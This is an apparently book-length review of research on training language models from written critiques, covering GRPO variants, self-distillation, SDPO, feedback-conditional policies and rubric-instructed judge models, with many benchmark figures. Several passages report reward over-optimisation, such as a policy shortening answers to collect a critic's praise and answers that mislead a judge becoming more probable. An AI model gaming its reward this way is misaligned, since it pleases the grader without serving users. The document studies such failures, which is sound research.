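GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, would compare each revision's reward with the average for all revisions of answers to the same prompt. This fails when the critiques work too well. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each of N revisions succeeds independently with probability p. If they all succeed or all fail, their rewards are identical and every advantage is zero. The probability of no update is therefore

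p^N + (1 − p)^N

The experiments used groups of eight. If each revision succeeds 95% of the time, the probability that all eight succeed or all eight fail is 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or about 66%, so about two thirds of the groups provide no training signal. At a success rate of 99%, the probability rises to 92%. The policy's first attempts, made without a critique, may still fail most of the time.

Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead:

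advantage of a revision = its reward − average reward of the first attempts

If three of eight first attempts succeed and all eight revisions do, each revision now has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. When all the revisions succeed, the update is zero only if all the first attempts succeeded too, and then there is nothing left to learn from that prompt.

Stories rarely all get the same score, but a weaker form of the problem remains. The four stories in the earlier example scored 60, 70, 80 and 50, an average of 65. Suppose their revisions score 82, 84, 83 and 83. The revisions' advantages are −1, +1, 0 and 0 when measured against their own average of 83, and these differences may be just noise. Their advantages are +17, +19, +18 and +18 when measured against the first attempts' average of 65, so the policy learns to write more like all four revisions.

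Comparing each revision with its first attempt would also avoid the collapse. Song and colleagues rejected this because a single first attempt is a noisier standard than an average of eight. This comparison would also give no weight to a good revision of an already good answer.

### Why the researchers dropped the correction

The policy writes its revisions with a critique in the prompt, but the update changes what it writes without one. Importance weights can correct for this mismatch. With these weights, the reference probability is π(y′|x′), the probability of the revision when the critique is in the prompt, and revisions that the policy would seldom write without the critique get less weight. On average, the resulting update equals the one that would improve first attempts.

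In practice, the weights vary too much to be useful. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. On a set of competition maths problems, the probabilities with and without the critique differed by an average of about 14% per token. Over a solution of roughly 1,100 tokens, that became a factor of more than 10⁶¹. A few answers with very large weights can then dominate an update. The researchers tried capping the weights, but training was still unstable.

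They got better results by leaving the weights out, which gives the update

change in weights ∝ Σ (reward of y′ − average reward of first attempts) × ∇log π(y′|x)

This is no longer an exact step towards better first attempts. If all the revisions beat the first attempts by a similar margin, it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the revisions, with a strength set by that margin. This may push the policy towards text it would be very unlikely to produce without the critique.

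ILF's fine-tuning step is close to a special case of Song and colleagues' method in which successful revisions have a weight of one and all others have a weight of zero. They tested this special case on logic puzzles and maths, and it did worse than their own method. It never makes a bad revision less probable, and it gives a success on an easy prompt as much weight as a success on a hard one.

### Results on writing

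The policy in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and the critic was the much larger Qwen3-235B. For writing, the researchers trained the policy on story prompts from LitBench, a collection of stories labeled with human preferences. They tested it on other LitBench prompts and on WritingBench, a set of about 1,000 practical tasks in fields such as law, finance and education. Language models scored the answers from 1 to 10. All the scores below are for first attempts, without a critique.

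| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO on first attempts | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| GRPO on first attempts and revisions | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Feedback Descent | 8.25 | 5.30 |
| Self Distillation | 8.80 | 6.71 |

The two GRPO rows support the argument for a separate update. The policy trained with GRPO on both attempts scored 8.02 on LitBench when it could see a critique, but its first attempts scored only 6.41, lower than those of a policy that had never trained with critiques. It had learned to revise but not to write better first drafts. After Self Distillation, the policy's first attempts scored 8.80, higher than the GRPO policy's revisions, and a critique raised the score only to 9.20.

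Feedback Descent uses critiques and comparisons between answers to improve the instructions in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Song and colleagues had to write their own version because no code was available, and for writing tasks they gave it only 20 training examples and 16 for choosing the best prompt. It still achieved 88% of Self Distillation's improvement on LitBench. Perhaps the model could already write the kind of story that the judge preferred and only needed the right instructions. On WritingBench, Feedback Descent scored below the untrained model, probably because it had tuned its instructions for stories. Training the weights had a clearer advantage there, although Self Distillation gained only one point out of ten.

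The judging limits what we can conclude from these scores. No human experts read the results. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the WritingBench answers against criteria specific to each task. The study doesn't name the LitBench judge, so the model that wrote the critiques may also have scored the stories.

### Critiques or just second attempts?

To test whether the wording of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a single sentence telling the policy that its previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self Distillation then worked considerably worse. But they ran this test only on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars and on competition maths, both of which have answer keys.

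On such tasks, a critique can help a policy that is stuck on a wrong answer. In one puzzle, the policy had to find a path through a grid, and ordinary GRPO led it to answer "infeasible" every time. The critic pointed out a valid move that the policy had missed, and the policy found the path when it revised its answer. After Self Distillation, the policy solved 83% of these puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 38.5% after GRPO. Story scores vary even among weak drafts, so GRPO nearly always has something to learn from, and critiques help less in this way.

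Song and colleagues don't report a comparable test for stories, in which the policy would be given only its score or just asked for a second draft. In the older experiment with summaries, asking for a better version produced much of the improvement without any critique. The same could be true of their stories, so the LitBench result is stronger evidence for training on revisions than for written critiques. For tasks with an answer key, *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) describes a related method that uses no critiques. The model learns to revise its reasoning based on whether an attempt was right or wrong, and then to produce the revised version directly.

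Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on more subjective tasks in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate people, such as fictional characters or chatbot users. They put first attempts and revisions into one group and compared each answer's score with the group's average. In the example of the four stories, that average would be 74, and the revisions would still score about nine points above it. Across ten tests, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.678 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.726 with critiques.

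The gains were uneven. Critiques raised the score for pursuing private goals in a conversation from 0.423 to 0.470, and the policy kept secrets better than it did under GRPO. But the score for playing literary characters fell from 0.541 to 0.512. Several of the other tests were multiple-choice questions or puzzles with known answers, so the average is weaker evidence about hard-to-verify tasks than it appears.

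### Every revision still needs a reward

Self Distillation learns from critiques, but it also needs scores. It uses the rewards for first attempts to set a standard, then compares each revision's reward with that standard. In maths an answer key supplies both rewards, but in Song and colleagues' writing experiments a judge model supplied them, so over-optimisation is a risk here too.

The method also uses far more critiques than ILF. Each training step had 32 prompts with eight answers each, for up to 256 critiques and 512 rewards. A human expert who spent ten minutes on each critique would need up to 43 hours per step. ILF used 5,000 critiques in its largest experiment, and this method could use that many in 20 steps. Self Distillation in this form depends on a model that can produce both critiques and scores, and a human expert could supply only a small part of either.

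### Rewriting from the last mistake

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) presents a method that revises only the part of an answer that follows its last mistake. The method addresses a weakness in a common form of distillation, in which a student model writes a solution and a stronger teacher model predicts the likely next words at each point. A teacher given a flawed solution tends to continue the flaw. On maths problems that the teacher could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% when it started afresh to 29% when it had to continue from late in a student's incorrect solution. In half of those failures, the teacher reached the same wrong answer as the student.

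The same teacher could still find the mistakes when asked to look for them. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it listed were real, however badly it did at continuing the solution. The new method makes use of this ability:

1. The student solves a problem, and a program compares the result with the reference answer.
2. If the result is wrong, the teacher reads the solution alongside the reference answer and lists the mistakes with a short correction for each.
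3. The student keeps its solution up to the end of the paragraph with the last mistake, reads the critique and the reference answer, and writes the rest again.
4. The teacher scores each token of the new ending with the critique in view, and the student trains on it without the critique.

A student with 1.7 billion weights averaged 54.7% on six maths tests, up from 50.1% with ordinary distillation, and one with 0.6 billion averaged 38.9%, up from 34.8%. When the larger student saw the reference answer without the critique, its score fell by 5.9 points, to below that of ordinary distillation, probably because it had learned to state answers without deriving them. Replacing both the critique and the answer with generic feedback lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so about two thirds of the gain remained without specific advice. However, the critique may have determined where the rewriting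 began, and these comparisons used a single training run each.

Leaving the reference answer out of the student's feedback lowered the score by just 0.85 points. But the method also uses the answer key to choose which solutions need a critique and to help the teacher find the mistakes, so this result doesn't show that it would work without one. The paper acknowledges that other tasks would need a reward model or a critic that can judge correctness on its own. In a test where the teacher had no reference answer, about three quarters of the errors it listed were real, which is somewhat encouraging, but the test didn't measure how many errors it missed.

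A story has no answer key, so an expert would have to decide which drafts to revise and where the fault in each begins. That might work for a good story with a weak ending, because the policy could keep everything before the ending. It would help less with a story whose premise is dull, because the fault begins in the first paragraph and leaves nothing worth keeping.

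## Training on the critique itself

Training on revised answers works only if a model can turn the critique into a better answer, and in the summary experiment even the best revisions often missed the critique's main point. Other methods skip the rewriting: some use the critique to re-score the words of the original answer, and some train the policy to predict the critique. Another treats the critique as a description of the answer, and later prompts the policy for answers that fit a more positive description. Most of the evidence comes from maths, puzzles and code, where answer keys exist.

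### Scoring each word with the critique in view

A critique can show which part of a story was dull. To use that information, the training program feeds the policy its own answer again with the critique in the prompt, and recomputes each token's probability without generating new text. The update then shifts each token's probability in the same direction that the critique did.

For a prompt x and critique c, the advantage of the token yₜ at position t is

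Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

where y₍<t₎ stands for all the tokens before it. Suppose the lighthouse story contains the words "Suddenly the lamp died", and the critique tells the writer to cut "suddenly" and let the event itself surprise the reader. The probabilities might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the critique | Probability with the critique | Advantage |
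|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| lamp | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| died | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.18 |

The update would strongly push down the probability of "Suddenly" and barely change the probabilities of the other words in the sentence. GRPO would have given every token in the story the same advantage.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call this method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It differs from Song and colleagues' Self Distillation, which trains on a revised answer. In one SDPO example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". Adding this feedback to the prompt changed the model's probabilities mainly where the code sets the end of the range, though the model had not seen a corrected program.

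The full method also covers words that the policy could have written instead. At each position it compares the probabilities of the 100 likeliest tokens and reduces

loss = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎), π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎))

which is the distance between the policy without the critique (the student) and the same policy with it (the teacher). Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the policy could lower the loss simply by learning to ignore critiques.

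### Strong results on code, modest ones elsewhere

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest questions. The feedback was error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program from the same group of attempts if there was one. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the questions before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. When the researchers averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less, so both the content of the feedback and its placement on particular words contributed.

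The method depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt. SDPO's gain over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The teacher also has to change slowly, if at all. When the teacher was always identical to the current policy, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and one that slowly followed the policy did slightly better.

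Adding a correct program to the error messages in the prompt raised accuracy after 60 training steps from 39.9% to 48.3%. A story has no correct solution to show, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for stories, and it is slightly below what GRPO reached with somewhat longer training. SDPO also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use (70.2% against 66.6%), but correct attempts were the only feedback in those runs, so the results are not evidence about critiques.

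The main experiment without an answer key used complaints and requests from ordinary users. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, took 14,000 logged conversations with older OpenAI models and treated each follow-up message as feedback on the answer before it. For example, if a user asked for "YES or NO" and got a full sentence, training on the user's complaint lowered the probability of the extra words. The table shows scores before and after training on three tests, all of which compare the model's answers with reference answers.

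| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |

The larger model's gain in creative writing is encouraging because SDPO had lowered the same score from 13.7 to 11.1 in the code experiment. But two versions of another model, Olmo 3, gained 0 and 1.8 points on creative writing. The experiment also compared each model only with its own starting point, so it can't show whether training a reward model on the same conversations would have worked better. An expert's critique should contain more information than a user's complaint, but the experiment didn't test that.

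A rubric can replace the critique in the teacher's prompt. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, trained one model to write criteria for each science question, then used those criteria to re-score another model's answers. Two of their six tests used open-ended questions that a judge marks against a rubric. The method scored 55.7 on one of these, against 52.9 for GRPO with the rubric as the source of reward, and 68.6 on the other, against 69.9 for GRPO. Keeping the criteria as text therefore had no consistent advantage over turning them into a score. The criteria also describe what any good answer to the question needs, so unlike a critique, they can't show which sentence of a particular answer was wrong.

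### What word-by-word scoring can miss

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, object that SDPO judges each token on its own and ignores where it leads. The policy's choice of an early token affects which later text it writes, and so how far student and teacher disagree further on. If Dₜ is their disagreement at position t, an exact update would include a further term,

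Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) × (Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁ + …)

and would make a token less probable when large disagreements follow it. SDPO leaves this term out. Agrawal and colleagues constructed a two-step decision problem in which a policy trained without the term ends up with an average reward of 1/3, while one trained with it reaches 2/5.

A mystery might have a slack final third because it reveals the murderer in its first paragraph. If the critique complains only about the final third, the teacher may treat the first paragraph as acceptable. The update then targets the slack sentences, and the policy keeps revealing the murderer too early. A critique that identifies the early reveal as the cause could prevent this, because the teacher has the critique in context from the first token. How serious the omission is for stories therefore depends partly on how well the expert diagnoses the fault.

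Their other objection is that moving towards a better teacher can make the policy worse. Suppose a policy writes excellent, mediocre and bad stories, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0:

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Teacher | 55% | 1% | 44% | 0.555 |

The teacher writes excellent stories more often than the student does, and bad ones less often. But the largest relative difference is in mediocre stories, which the student writes 40 times as often as the teacher, so the first small step (an idealised version of the update) mostly makes those less likely. For every three percentage points of probability taken from mediocre stories, about two go to bad stories and one to excellent ones, and the average reward falls.

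If training continued with this teacher, the policy would eventually match it and score 0.555, so the decline in this example is temporary. In practice, the teacher changes along with the policy and researchers stop training early, so a temporary decline could matter. Agrawal and colleagues propose sampling continuations from the teacher and training the student to make them more probable. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher could be a human expert who continues the text. Their method generally did better than SDPO on science, code and maths problems, all of which have checkable answers.

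### Why the teacher needs a critique and not just the right answer

Many experiments on word-by-word scoring put a correct solution in the teacher's prompt instead of a critique. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares the two on maths problems. The critic, a larger model given the correct solution, copied the correct steps of the policy's answer word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. After training with these critiques, the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 35.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 30.6% when the teacher's prompt contained the correct solution and 19.7% with GRPO.

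The token advantages suggest why. A correct solution lowered the probability of nearly everything the policy had written, including correct steps, because it usually takes a different route or uses different notation. The critique lowered probabilities mainly around the mistake. When the critic called a step correct without repeating it, the probabilities of that step still fell. Repeating correct steps helped because language models tend to repeat text that is already in their prompt. For the same reason, repeating mistakes in the critique causes trouble, which may be why Hübotter and colleagues got worse results when they showed the teacher the whole original attempt.

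The experiment was small, with 282 training problems and 30 test problems. Each figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the policy, chosen using the test problems. With 12 attempts per problem, the lead over the correct solution is about 19 answers out of 360. An expert who wants to protect a good passage in a story might still do well to quote it rather than just praise it.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, directly measured whether the teacher responds to mistakes. They collected wrong solutions to logic puzzles and maths problems and had other models mark the sentences where the reasoning failed. They then compared the teacher's probabilities just after the first mistake with those after correct sentences in the same solution. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, for Qwen3-1.7B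 re-scoring its own solutions. A useful teacher would have a positive "reaction", meaning its probabilities change more at the mistake, and a negative "correction", meaning it makes the mistaken text less likely.

| In the teacher's prompt | Reaction, puzzles | Reaction, maths | Correction, puzzles | Correction, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.11 | −0.14 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | +0.99 | −0.62 | −0.90 |
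| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | +0.25 | −0.07 | −0.14 |

GPT-5.2 had seen the same correct solution as the teacher, so its critiques contained no extra information about the problem. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding a mistake takes reasoning, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while assigning probabilities to a finished text. The quality of the critic also matters. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage close to a real mistake in 57% to 67% of the wrong solutions, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20%. In one self-critique, Qwen3-1.7B listed five "errors" and described each as correct.

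Each critique quoted passages from the solution and gave a reason for each. When the researchers removed one or the other, they found that the quotations did most to direct the teacher to the right place, while the reasons did most to lower the probability of the mistaken text. On the puzzles, the correction score was −0.62 with both, −0.47 with only the reason and −0.16 with only the quotation. A human expert's critique would probably also benefit from including both.

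The critique's better-placed signals did not produce a clearly better model than the correct solution did. A model trained with GRPO scored 50.9% on puzzles larger than those in its training set. Adding critique-based scoring raised this by 5.5 points, and adding a method based on the correct solution raised it by 5.8. Using both gave 60.6%, or 59.3% when the model wrote its own critiques. The two sources seem to complement each other, but the training set had only 320 puzzles.

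Three other papers from 2026, all on maths or reasoning, give further reasons for doubt about teachers that see solutions:

- *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that a model solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems within eight attempts unaided and 95.9% with the solution in view, yet good solvers of this kind could still be bad teachers.
- A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), cites relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length before answering, and ranks extra information as riskier the more it gives away the solution.
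- In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as teachers that saw the solution. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length and the student didn't, whatever else the teacher had in its prompt.

Kara and Ersoy paired a reasoning teacher with a non-reasoning student, so some of their method's large lead over GRPO may come from this pairing rather than from the feedback. Their comparison between critiques and solutions is more reliable, since both used the same pairing.

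None of these tests involved writing, and one result may not carry over to it. After a mistake in a puzzle, the critique often made a word like "Wait" or "But" the most likely next word, because the policy could still correct itself. A storyteller can't interrupt a story to withdraw a dull paragraph, so the useful signal would have to fall on the paragraph itself.

### Teaching the policy to predict the critique

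A simpler use of the critique is to make the policy write it. In Feedback Modeling, Song and colleagues show the policy a prompt x and its answer y, and train it to reproduce the expert's critique c:

critique loss = −log π(c | x, y)

The prompt here includes an instruction to give feedback. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the words of the critique, and it doesn't directly change the probability of the answer. Song and colleagues combine it with reinforcement learning on first attempts and revisions, so that training maximises

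average reward − λ × critique loss

where λ sets how much the critiques count. The policy and the critic's imitator share the same weights, and the hope is that learning to recognise faults changes those weights in ways that also help to avoid them.

Song and colleagues argue that this helps most when success is rare. If one answer in 1,000 succeeds, a group of eight contains no success 99.2% of the time, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. In general, if a share ε of answers succeeds, estimating even one component of the right update takes on the order of 1/ε answers. Every word of a critique, however, provides a training signal, even when the answer failed. They also argue that the few successes tend to push the weights in only a few directions, while varied critiques cover others. Their proof of this assumes a simplified policy and a fixed set of answers, so it applies at best to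 the start of training.

The first column of scores in the table comes from the same reinforcement learning without the critique loss, so it is the fairest comparison. The puzzle and maths scores are shares of correct answers, and the writing scores run from 1 to 10.

| Test | GRPO on first attempts and revisions | With Feedback Modeling | Self Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 0.352 | 0.880 | 0.802 |
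| MATH500 | 0.523 | 0.567 | 0.548 |
| LitBench stories | 6.41 | 8.40 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench | 6.29 | 6.39 | 6.71 |

Feedback Modeling was thus tested on tasks without an answer key. It added almost two points on stories but only 0.1 on the wider range of writing tasks, and Self Distillation did better on both. Language models produced these scores, so the reservations already described apply. The argument about rare success doesn't explain the gain on stories, because GRPO rarely lacks a signal there. Perhaps the critiques helped the policy represent the qualities the judge scored, but the experiments don't establish this.

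A policy trained this way can also criticise its own drafts when no expert is available. On puzzles and maths, further rounds of self-criticism and revision raised accuracy, though the gains levelled off after a few. Song and colleagues didn't report this test for stories.

Training a model only to predict critiques isn't enough if the critiques are vague. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, fine-tuned a model only to write critiques, using brief, general comments from a small OpenAI model as examples. Its average score on five maths tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Earlier work had succeeded with detailed critiques, so the vague comments probably explain much of the drop. The model also had no simultaneous reinforcement learning to keep its answers accurate.

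### Training agents to explain their mistakes

An agent is a model that acts over many turns, for example by searching a shop's website or changing a customer's booking. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on critiques of individual actions. For each wrong action, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, acted as the expert and wrote an explanation of the mistake and the action the agent should have taken. Each training example kept the wrong action in the conversation, followed by a message pointing out that it was wrong. The agent was trained to respond with the explanation and then the right action. After training, the agents worked without any critiques.

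This design lets the researchers separate the effect of the explanation from that of the correction. Across four agents and two sets of tasks, training on both raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over training on corrected actions alone. One pairing of agent and task set gained 27 points, and without it the average gain is 5.6. Agents that learned only to write the explanation beat those that learned only the correction in all eight cases, by five points on average, even though the explanation-only agents never trained on the right action for those turns.

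Imitating a better agent was much less reliable than training on critiques. When the three smaller agents imitated the expert's shopping sessions, their success rates fell from between 24% and 43% to between 15% and 19%. They learned to search like the expert but not when to stop, so they ran out of turns without buying anything. Critiques avoided this problem because they addressed situations the agents had got into themselves. For customer service, however, imitation worked slightly better than critiques for two of the three agents.

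Zeng and colleagues also tested what the critic needs to know. Their expert normally saw information that was hidden from the agent, including the reference actions and the criteria for success, and had detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake. They removed each in turn for customer-service tasks:

| Agent | Before training | Full critic | Critic without hidden information | Critic without detailed instructions |
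|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 46.6% | 34.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 52.1% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 60.7% |

The critic's hidden information about the task mattered more than its instructions on how to criticise. Removing the information lowered scores by 7.5 points on average, while removing the instructions lowered them by 2.7. A critic without the hidden information still helped every agent, but the two Gemma agents scored lower with its critiques than the 35.9% and 49.7% they had reached with simple corrections from the fully informed expert.

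Knowledge may even matter more than general ability. When Gemma 4 31B criticised its own actions and could see the hidden information, its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in shopping. Both tasks have automatic checks, and the hidden information amounts to an answer key. Stories have neither, so the critic's advantage would have to come from an expert's knowledge of what makes a story good, which a model standing in for the expert may not have.

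The critiques in this study came in batches, on answers the agent had already produced, which would suit a human expert better than giving feedback at every training step. Training on a second batch, which covered the trained agents' new mistakes, raised shopping success by another 5.3 points on average but had mixed effects in customer service. In a trial with one agent, reinforcement learning also ended about five points higher when it started from the critique-trained version instead of the original model.

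### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues' main method puts the critique before the answer. The training program collects answers with their critiques, then trains the policy to produce each answer from the prompt and the critique. A dull story becomes an example of what to write when the expected critique is "dull and predictable". After training, the user supplies praise in place of the critique, and the policy writes an answer that the praise would fit. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

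In the ideal case, training gives each answer y the probability

π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

where π₀ is the starting policy and p(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic would respond to y with critique c. Suppose 80% of a policy's stories have predictable endings and 20% have surprising ones. The critic writes "the ending surprised me" about 10% of the predictable group and 90% of the surprising group. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so a policy asked for a story that fits this comment should write a surprising ending 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of the time. Nobody has to give any story a score, and a story with mixed reviews is as usable as a good one.

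A negative critique thus has opposite effects in the two methods that put it in the prompt. In SDPO, the critique in the prompt is about an earlier attempt, and the policy's probabilities move away from the fault. In Luo and colleagues' method, it describes the answer to come, so the policy learns to produce the fault when given such a critique. Their trained model solved 68.5% of problems on one maths test with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. The untrained model had solved 63.8%, so most of the difference came from the trained model doing worse when prompted with criticism.

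Training once on answers from the starting model gave modest results, and Luo and colleagues added an online stage. The policy writes answers with praise in the prompt, a critic writes new critiques of them, and the policy trains on each answer paired with the critique it actually received. If the critic finds fault with an answer, the policy learns to associate that answer with criticism instead of praise. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-5-nano supplied the critiques as well as the scores for GRPO.

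| Training | Average on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Answers with critiques, offline | 28.8% |
| Answers with critiques, then online stage | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

The method matched GRPO's accuracy without using the scores as rewards. GPT-5-nano gave its answers lower scores than GRPO's, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the method is less prone to over-optimisation. That would be valuable for stories, but the formula favours whatever answers the critic is likely to praise, so answers that mislead the critic become more probable along with good ones. When the critic praised concise answers, the policy wrote shorter ones, received more praise and shortened them again, until the researchers removed comments about length.

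Training also worked with comments in the style of an ordinary user. The maths average was 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer under the same settings. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, though, and real users are likely to be less consistent.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on maths, general reasoning and following precise instructions, but not on writing or any other task without an answer key. They needed answer keys for the offline stage, where they kept only problems that the model sometimes solved and chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to pick out the praise for later prompts. An expert could do that sorting for stories, but the online stage would take far too long. In the main maths run, each round required critiques of 8,192 new answers, which would take a human expert almost 1,400 hours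 at ten minutes each.

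## Instructing a judge model with the expert's critiques

Critiques can also shape a judge model, which then scores every rollout in the expert's place. The easiest way to do this is to add the critiques to the judge's prompt, since ten fit easily and the judge's weights don't have to change. Ye and Benton tested how well such instructions can work on two tasks where a stronger model stood in for the expert.

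### Two tasks, two experts and an uninstructed judge

| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge model | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training prompts | 500 | about 300 |
| Test prompts | 150 | 60 |
| Gain from training on the expert's own scores | 39 points | 18 points |
| Share of that gain with an uninstructed judge | 8% | 39% |

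Each prompt suggested a topic of one to five words and asked for a story of about 1,000 words. The expert was instructed to value logical coherence and sound technique, mark down clichés and open philosophising, and have no preference between themes. It wrote a detailed critique that cited specific passages, then reasoned about the score, then gave a number from 0 to 100.

The research prompts were real project proposals from two training programmes for AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. For each proposal, the policy had to plan the best first experiment in enough detail that someone could carry it out in about a week. On the expert's scale, 50 meant a plan by a median alignment researcher and 100 meant one by a world-class researcher.

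The expert's scores have four to five points of noise. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a story that deserves five points more than another will get the lower score about 22% of the time. Direct training can tolerate this because it averages over many scores, but a handful of scores is weak evidence of which of two similar stories is better.

The uninstructed judge was a copy of the starting policy with the expert's grading prompt and no critiques. Training on its scores raised the expert's score by about three points for stories and seven for research plans before over-optimisation set in. Even these gains required the expert to score saved versions of the policy every 50 to 100 steps, so that Ye and Benton could pick the last one before the decline.

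### From ten critiques to a reward

Ye and Benton's main prompting method turns critiques into rubrics and repeats the process as the policy changes:

1. The current policy writes new answers to training and validation prompts.
2. The expert critiques and scores them, and the program stores the results for reuse.
3. The expert reads ten graded answers and writes a rubric for the judge.
4. The judge applies the rubric to validation answers that the expert has also scored. The program measures how well the two agree on which answers to a prompt are better than average.
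5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has 20 candidate rubrics for stories, or ten for research plans. The three that agree best with the expert together supply the reward.
6. The policy trains for 50 steps. The judge grades each rollout several times, and the reward is the average.
7. The expert scores 100 new answers. If the average has fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last check, training continues from step 6. Otherwise the loop returns to step 1.

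The frequent checks are there because Ye and Benton found it hard to repair a policy once over-optimisation had occurred.

In step 3, the expert sees the judge's reasoning and score for each answer beside its own. It is instructed to look for faults the judge regularly overlooks and criteria the judge weights too heavily or too lightly. It ignores whether the judge is generally too harsh or too lenient, because that wouldn't change the advantages. It then writes scoring guidance simple enough for a weak model to follow, including how to add up the points.

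Ye and Benton compare this step to an expert writing a rubric by hand. It may be easier for Claude than for a person, since Bridgewater's investors had trouble explaining their decisions.

### Most of the expert's work goes on measurement

Writing one rubric takes ten graded answers, so writing all 20 story rubrics takes at most 200. Choosing between the candidates takes 800 scored stories (16 for each of 50 prompts) or 960 scored research plans, and every check adds another 100. At ten minutes per story, a human editor could write the critiques for one rubric in under two hours but would need about 133 hours to score the 800 validation stories.

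Two rubrics written from the same answers can differ noticeably in how well they match the expert, and measuring the match reliably takes about 1,000 scored answers. However, the same validation answers can be used for every rubric, so testing 20 rubrics takes no more expert time than testing two. These answers also need only scores, which a human could give without writing a full critique each time.

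The entire story run reused stored answers and needed about 3,000 expert samples, roughly a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. A human spending ten minutes on each sample would still need 500 hours.

### Rubrics, worked examples and separate prompts

Ye and Benton also tried writing separate instructions for each prompt and giving the judge complete examples of the expert's grading. The table shows how much of the performance gap each method recovered.

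| Judge's instructions | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading prompt only | 8% | 39% |
| One set of rubrics for all prompts | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Five worked examples for all prompts | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
| A rubric for each prompt | minimal gain | no improvement |
| Worked examples for each prompt | about 35% | no improvement |

The story run went through four rounds of rubrics, but performance hardly rose after the first. In later rounds the judge gave nearly every story close to full marks, so the policy had little difference between rollouts to learn from. The research-plan run also stopped improving after the first of its three rounds. It used about a thirtieth as many expert samples as direct training.

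With some prompts containing five worked examples, the judge's assessments of the starting policy's stories closely matched the expert's. During training, however, over-optimisation came sooner than with rubrics, and new examples from the changed policy did little to restore the agreement.

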